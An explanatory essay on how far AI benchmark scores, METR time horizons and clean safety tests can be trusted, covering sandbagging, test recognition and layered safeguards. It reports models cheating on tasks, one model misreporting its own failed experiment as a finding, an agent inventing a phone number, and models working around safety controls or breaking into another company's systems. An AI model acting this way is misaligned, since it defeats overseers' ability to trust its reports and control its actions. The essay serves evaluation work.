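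The method also showed that equal scores can come from different patterns of variation. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and trials, the tables score would therefore have a smaller margin of error as an estimate of accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, but a larger one as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions.

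Models scored lowest on the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, so a version with more chemistry would have given lower scores. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the models' accuracy, so the writers couldn't have relied on those ratings to balance the test.

Neither margin covers tasks unlike those in the pool. Suppose 60% of a company's work resembles the 200 questions in the example, and nobody has tested the model on the rest. The model's accuracy is probably between 71.2% and 78.8% on the similar work, but it could be anywhere from 43% to 87% on all the work. The untested work accounts for 40 of those roughly 44 percentage points.

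### How tasks get into a pool

To run hundreds of tasks on every new model, evaluators need tasks that are cheap to run and that a program can grade. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that these requirements bias the results both upward and downward.

A task that a program can grade must have a precise goal. Developers can use the same kind of task to train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Kapoor and colleagues note that some platforms for running benchmarks also serve as training platforms. Even if benchmark makers withhold the test questions, a model may have practiced on very similar ones. Its score then overstates how well it does on work that can't be graded automatically.

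Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. They state what the model should do and take place in a *sandbox*, a sealed computer environment where little unexpected happens. Automatic grading can miss flaws. SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, counts a solution as correct if it passes certain tests, but the software's maintainers would reject many of these solutions.

Scores can also be too low. A web-browsing agent may fail a task it could otherwise have done because a site requires proof that the user is human. Budgets also limit the size of the tasks evaluators can use. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, and no evaluator could afford hundreds of tasks of that size for each new model.

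Some benchmark makers ask professionals to write the tasks, to bring them closer to real work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one such pool, APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The makers then used language models to make them harder, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how far this had moved the tasks from actual work.

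Two pools of paid work can give very different impressions of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, a collection of job tasks from across the US economy. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, met that standard on 6.3% of projects. The best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out.

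Both results can be right, because the pools contain different kinds of work. But a headline that AI "matches experts" on economically valuable tasks, or that it fails at 84% of them, would leave out which tasks were tested.

### One task in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and researchers study in detail what it did. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles if they record the help they give. The 17 researchers plan to run these evaluations regularly in a project called CRUX. The open-world tests of website fingerprinting, by contrast, added unlisted websites but still scored thousands of inputs automatically.

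For the first one, the researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as putting a privacy policy on the web, filling out Apple's forms and getting through its review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own computer, email account and developer account, which took the researchers about eight hours to set up.

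The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find the login details the researchers had given it, so a person had to step in. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number when it should have asked for the real one, and the review went through anyway. The finished app worked well, apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

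A benchmark of programming tasks would have missed most of this, including the phone number. But the experiment was a single run, and an agent that succeeds only one time in 20 could have passed it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the agent would succeed again, or about how it would do on other apps, since this one was deliberately simple.

One success can still be enough for some purposes. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to warn that spammers might soon use agents to flood the App Store, and they told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. At $25 per attempt, even an agent that succeeded one time in 20 would cost a spammer about $500 per published app, if Apple didn't block the account after the first few failures. But a company that wants to use an agent for its own app submissions would need to know the success rate.

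Kapoor and colleagues list other weaknesses of open-world evaluations. It is hard to compare two agents because the difference between runs may be larger than the difference between agents. The internet changes, so a later agent may find hints that an earlier one couldn't. Judging the result can take an expert a long time, and the records of a long run may be too large for anyone to read in full.

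It can also be unclear how much of a result is due to human help. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and produced solutions that gamed the goal, but one succeeded with guidance from a person. Readers therefore need to know whether a result shows what an agent can do alone or with help.

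### Two models with almost the same index score

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of the index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

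Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. The two models at the top of the index also scored highest here, at 65% each.

The 65% in this October test is the share of requirements a model met, not the share of tasks it completed. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. If the test had counted only finished tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does, both models would have scored zero.

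Newer models fell short too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None met the employee standard, including the two models at the top of the index, so even the highest index score didn't mean a model could take over the work.

The unmet requirements can also be the most important ones. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee would have to notice the mistake and redo the experiment, even if the rest of the report met every requirement.

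Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated. But if evaluators drop each task that models master, the average score can stay at 65% while models take over more of the work.

Epoch AI's own tasks are another fixed pool, and the models might rank differently on a different employer's tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. They also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, so a company that mainly writes software might prefer another model.

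### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's capability as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that METR expects the model to succeed at half the time. METR calculates this from a fixed suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result depends on that suite even though its unit is hours instead of a percentage.

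METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For others, it uses an estimate. It then has the model try each task six times, and people check runs in which the model may have cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

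chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the fraction is one half, whatever b is. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have these chances:

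| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 20 hours | 12% |

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 had always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

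A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks in the suite. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new estimates for the same models.

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks | Horizon on 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
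| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

According to METR, the changes came mostly from the new tasks and random variation, and in small part from new testing software. The old estimates were uncertain, and the new ones generally fall within their margins of error. For GPT-5, the new margin runs from about two to eight hours. But the trend also changed, with the horizon of the best models since 2023 doubling every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and concludes that evaluators need to define the population of tasks they want to measure.

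Even within the suite, a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

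### When models run out of hard tasks

A task suite is *saturated* when the best models succeed on nearly all of it. On an ordinary benchmark, scores then bunch together near 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit, so it keeps rising, but the estimate depends on fewer and fewer failures.

For example, suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 that each take a person 16 hours, and that b stays at 0.86. A model that completes 16 of them has an 80% success rate, which puts its horizon at five times 16 hours, or 80 hours. With 18 successes, the horizon would be about 205 hours, and with 19, about 490 hours. With 20, the calculation gives no finite answer. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but the longest tasks still provide most of the information about the strongest models.

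METR's expanded suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of them. In January, METR wrote that the latest models could complete most of the suite. In May, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse a month later, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating. In the example with 20 tasks, counting two successes as failures because the model had cheated would reduce the horizon from about 205 hours to 80.

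METR published an extended task suite on November 20, 2026. The title of its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite contains much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

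Errors in the estimated human times affect METR's time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert.

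METR also added tasks that need judgment and whose answers a program can't check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

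### Time horizons at work

METR expects its horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable task. It warns that the people it timed had little background knowledge of the tasks, like a new employee or a freelancer. It also warns that models do substantially worse when people grade the overall quality of their work than when automatic tests score it.

Readers often drop these conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's company figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolated horizons were about nine hours and six hours.

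This is strong evidence against using the chart to predict the length of task a company can hand to a model. It doesn't test METR's measurements, because Naam had to estimate the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Part of the gap may also come from METR and companies measuring task length differently. A task that takes a newcomer five hours and an experienced employee one hour counts as five hours in METR's suite and perhaps as one inside the company. Nobody has shown how much of the gap this explains.

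According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The time horizon can therefore rise as fast as METR says while a researcher at OpenAI sees a much smaller change in the work a model can finish reliably.

### The case for fixed pools

The best argument for a fixed pool is that anyone can repeat the test. If two laboratories each invent a way to improve a model, they can try both on the same tasks and see which works better. Kapoor and colleagues, who want more open-world evaluations, accept that this means giving up the reproducibility and standardization that made benchmarks so successful. They recommend using both kinds of evaluation, for example by finding real-world tasks that agents can't yet do and turning some of them into a benchmark.

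A fixed pool also makes it possible to track progress. The Remote Labor Index may not represent most people's jobs, but scores rose from 2.5% to 15.8% on the same kind of project, judged in the same way, which is hard to explain unless agents got better at such projects. METR's horizons change with different assumptions about human times, but their doubling time holds up fairly well, because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast they grow. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there differ in length.

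Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. A model that is much better than another at science questions will usually be better at programming and mathematics. This pattern makes a combined index meaningful and explains why the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in October also did best on its office tasks. Similarly, the ranking of image classifiers hardly changed on the new ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues built.

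The correlation is most useful when models are far apart. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are nearly equal on the index, and which one ranks higher depends on the subject. The correlation also can't be used to convert a score on one pool of tasks into a success rate on another. Even if every benchmark ranked all models in the same order, knowing that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval wouldn't have been enough to predict that a later OpenAI model would complete 6.3% of freelance projects.

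A company choosing between two closely matched models can build a small pool from its own past assignments. If it gave a model 50 of them, once each, and the model completed 75%, the margin of error for similar assignments would be about 12 points. That is too wide to detect a small difference between the models, but the assignments would at least be the kind the company wants done.

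## Safety conclusions from tests that found nothing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users. If the tests find nothing, developers may conclude that the model can't do the dangerous thing, or won't misbehave. Both conclusions go beyond what the tests covered, much like trusting a mushroom because an app that recognizes only certain species didn't flag it as poisonous.

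### What the inference assumes

Suppose testers ask a model to break into 300 practice computer systems, and it fails every time. They also give it 300 chances to cheat an imaginary customer, and it takes none. We need several premises to conclude from these results that the model *cannot* break into computers, or *will not* cheat customers.

| Premise | Needed for | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
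| The testers would have noticed | Both | The model cheats in a way no grader recognizes |
| The tests resemble real use | Both | An attacker uses a method the testers didn't think of |
| There were enough trials | Both | The model cheats one customer in 10,000 |
| People will use the version that was tested | Both | The developer later gives the model new tools |
| The testers got the best out of the model | "Cannot" | Better instructions or software would have let it succeed |
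| The model tried to succeed | "Cannot" | It recognized the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging* |
| The model behaves the same outside tests | "Will not" | It recognized the test and behaved well for that reason |

The last two have become harder to take for granted. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

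How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how likely the tests were to find the problem if it was there. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model secretly sabotages some of its work. If the tests would catch a saboteur 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would catch one only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting sabotage in a model and testing for it, but the estimate covers only the kinds of sabotage they know how to plant. Accuracy estimates for lie detectors have the same limitation.

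### The rule of three

The number of trials is the easiest premise to check. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. A clean run of 300 would therefore happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 1% or more, which statisticians describe as 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

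For other numbers of trials, we set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 3% limit for Google's medical chatbot came from applying this *rule of three* to 98 conversations, none of which a doctor had to stop.

The trials have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the 300 chances to cheat were 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the model's behavior depended only on the situation, there would be only 30 independent trials. The limit would then be 10%.

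The rule also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a fraction ε of real inputs is of a kind that nobody tested, the model might fail on all of them, and the limit becomes:

(1 − ε) × 3/n + ε

With 300 clean trials and ε = 5%, this is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. The table shows that further testing of the same kind helps little.

| Clean trials | No untested inputs | 1% untested | 5% untested |
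|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

This is the same range as for overall accuracy, with failures in place of successes and ε in place of 1 − π. It is a worst case. A model that behaves well in 300 varied situations will usually behave well in some new ones too, but we can't tell from the trials alone how many.

Even a correct average can be misleading about misuse, because attackers choose their inputs. If 5% of all requests are of an untested kind, someone looking for a weakness can send only that kind, so ε is 100% for that person. Defenses that hold against a fixed list of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt.

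Some failures are also too rare for an ordinary test to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, while the company's own staff were using the model, it sometimes worked around safety controls or started helper programs with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 300 trials has a 3% chance of producing even one case, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 trials.

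### Why tests of dangerous abilities give a lower bound

A model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that tests establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but can't, by themselves, establish upper bounds.

In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% result was correct for the original setup, but it greatly understated what the model could do.

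When a model fails every trial of a test, the rule of three limits how often it would succeed if someone repeated the same test. The limit doesn't cover an attacker with better scaffolding, because that attacker is running a different test. Running a thousand trials with poor tools instead of a hundred therefore adds little evidence about what the model could do with better ones.

Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could, in principle, support an upper bound on misuse. A developer only needs to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. If the testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, and still find no way to cause harm, attackers will probably fail too.

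Testers can have advantages over attackers. A developer can give them a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and can train it further on the dangerous task. But attackers must not get the same version, so the argument depends on keeping the model's files secure. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and they judged in 2024 that evaluations fell well short of the standard. Testing conditions have since worsened in some respects. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and often have to share one connection with a usage cap.

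The argument is weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Such a model could use abilities that no human tester had brought out, or it could sandbag. Further training can make a sandbagging model show what it can do, but this requires examples of the task done well, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and nobody can supply those for an attack that no human has thought of.

### Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons

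Developers publish the results of such tests in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

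In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, quotes much of the evidence. Participants worked with the model on a scenario involving either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

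But none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and a poor judge of which technical details mattered.

This is better evidence than a test that found nothing, because the testers could see what went wrong. It is still partly a lower bound on the model's ability. The teams also reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. A team with better tools might have produced a more feasible plan, just as GPT-4 Turbo did better with better scaffolding. The scenarios also appear to be harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so the verdict depends on a model's weaknesses carrying over from one to the other.

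Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews many of these cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." If nobody specifies that result in advance, each new model can do a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. Mowshowitz also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

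Developers test models at intervals and expect milder abilities to appear before dangerous ones, as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart worry that the two could instead appear together, for example because a new technique improves both. A test that found nothing in one model would then provide little evidence about the next.

Even a correct verdict that a model "has not reached CB-2" does not mean the model is harmless, though a reader might take it that way. In June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." The model could help such people a great deal without being able to replace an expert.

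### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure what people can do with a model's help, rather than what the model can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet as they attempted hands-on laboratory tasks that modeled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

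Only 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the people without. The difference was not statistically significant. This test was much more realistic than exam questions, on which models were already beating experts. The result suggests that the exam scores exaggerated how much the models would help a beginner.

The result leaves open whether the models helped. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven, which would have doubled the completion rate. The group with AI models also did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

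The result's largest limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic now treats its newer models as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with a basic technical background. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't directly apply to CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. Finding out whether current models help beginners in the laboratory would require another trial, and those models would probably be old by the time the results came out.

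### Choosing versions until the tests pass

A clean result on a behavioral test is also weaker evidence of good behavior if the developer used the test to choose which version to release than if it tested the model only once. Anthropic takes *snapshots* of a model at various points in training, and the results in its system cards come from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. A developer could run the same tests on every snapshot, adjust the training whenever one failed, and release the first version that passed, which would guarantee that the released version had a clean result.

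One reason a clean result can mislead is luck. A version that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of a clean run in 300 trials. If a developer independently tests 20 such versions and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To keep 95% confidence after choosing among 20 versions, we have to raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 6/n, where n is the number of trials. For 300 trials, that means going from 1% to 2%. This effect is modest, and the developer can remove it by running 300 new trials on the chosen version, as long as they don't respond to a failure by simply choosing another version.

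More seriously, the changes may remove the misbehavior only in the situations the developer tests. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are sound, the other 50 tend to deceive, and the tests catch 49 of the deceptive ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, 51 remain, and 98% of those are sound. If the developer instead retrains the 49 until they pass, retraining might cure 25 of them and teach the other 24 to behave well only in situations like the tests. All 100 models would then pass, but only 75% would be sound.

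In this example, the retraining raised the number of sound models from 50 to 75, but it also made passing the tests less informative. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because the 24 flawed models would pass those too. To detect them, the developer would need to test the models in situations that differ in kind from those used in the retraining.

Some evidence suggests that reusing a test does less damage than feared. Classifiers did worse on Recht and colleagues' new photographs than on the ImageNet test they had been tuned to for years, but that tuning didn't seem to explain the drop. However, the new photographs were of the same kind as the old ones, so the comparison mostly addresses whether the classifiers' earlier scores were due to luck with particular photographs. It doesn't show whether a language model that has stopped deceiving people in tested situations has also stopped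 elsewhere.

Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to keep training a model until every test looks good. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit, and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. But outsiders still can't tell how much any one test influenced the training, so they don't know how much to discount its result.

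### What safety benchmarks look for

Many developers and researchers also use public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and sorts them by the kind of risk they test for.

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
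| New examples of risks that people already anticipate | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen behavior | 2 |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% cover only known risks, such as toxic language in response to a set list of prompts. That is reasonable if the makers say so, but the makers of only 72 benchmarks (34%) stated what their tests don't cover. For the rest, readers have to work out which risks a test could have missed when it found nothing.

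Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, score models mainly or entirely by the share of cases they pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A model that is rude in 1% of cases can therefore get the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of cases.

One recommendation is to combine a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. Suppose two services use models that both fail on 2% of a benchmark's harmful requests. If requests of that kind are one in 1,000 on the first service and one in 100 on the second, the first will have about 20 failures per million requests and the second about 200. Most benchmarks consist largely of difficult or hostile prompts, so this calculation often makes a model look safer than its raw score does. The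 calculation doesn't include harm from requests unlike any in the benchmark.

The review counts a little-used benchmark the same as a popular one, so it doesn't show what share of developers' testing is limited to known risks. Developers also run private tests, some of them more open-ended. But a search for unknown problems is hard to turn into a benchmark, because someone has to recognize the misbehavior to score it.

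Even when a test finds something, its design can make the result hard to interpret. In a test where models run a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in a range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are sound reasons for caution, but the second would apply equally to a low score, since a model that fails to influence simulated people might still influence real ones.

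### Safeguards and monitoring

Developers can reply that they don't rely on clean tests alone. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses several separate claims to argue that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of the training process, and the results of its alignment tests. Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient," comes close to stating the closed-world assumption. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than it believes.

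Anthropic also qualifies its biology verdicts. It called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote of its verdict on Mythos 5.1, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." A news story about either verdict can easily leave out the qualification.

The verdict also matters less if the developer takes precautions either way. According to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company was "unable to rule out" that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, and released it with stronger safeguards without having shown that it was dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model below CB-2, partly because it shares several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and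 Fable 5.1.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If the CB-2 verdict were wrong, an ordinary user would still have to get past Fable's safeguards.

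Part of the question is then about the safeguards rather than the model, and safeguards need their own tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. In a small demonstration, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each correctly answered 70% to 75% of questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally dangerous if the researchers had run only the knowledge test. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly, so the second test alone would have made it look much like o1.

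A low compliance rate may not be low enough to make a model safe. If a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Unlike testing, monitoring examines real use, so it can find situations that no tester imagined. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, but it found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. However, the system card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When a model is better at hiding what it does, finding no misbehavior is weaker evidence that there was none.

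Several layers of protection are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are independent, together they miss one in 100. But if 2% of dangerous requests are of a kind nobody at the company has thought of, both may miss all of them, which would raise the total to about 3%. A third layer designed by the same people with the same list of threats may miss them too, which would keep the total above 2%.

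A safeguard that passes its tests also has to be switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's Risk Report disclosed that, for 11 months, its filters for biological weapons did not cover exchanges with contractors. Contractors are a far smaller group than the public, which probably limited the danger. Still, any tests of the filters during those months would have measured protection that these exchanges didn't have.

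Safeguards that a developer adds at release cannot prevent harm during development. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

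## Reporting practices that keep the condition attached

Testers can prevent many misreadings of accuracy figures by how they design and report tests. Researchers have seldom checked whether the practices below change what readers believe. Most of the evidence is about whether a practice reveals something the usual figure doesn't show.

### Both error rates at the same setting

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric systems such as face recognition, has testers report error rates both for people in the database and for people outside it, measured at the same threshold. This stops a seller from quoting each rate at whichever threshold makes it look best.

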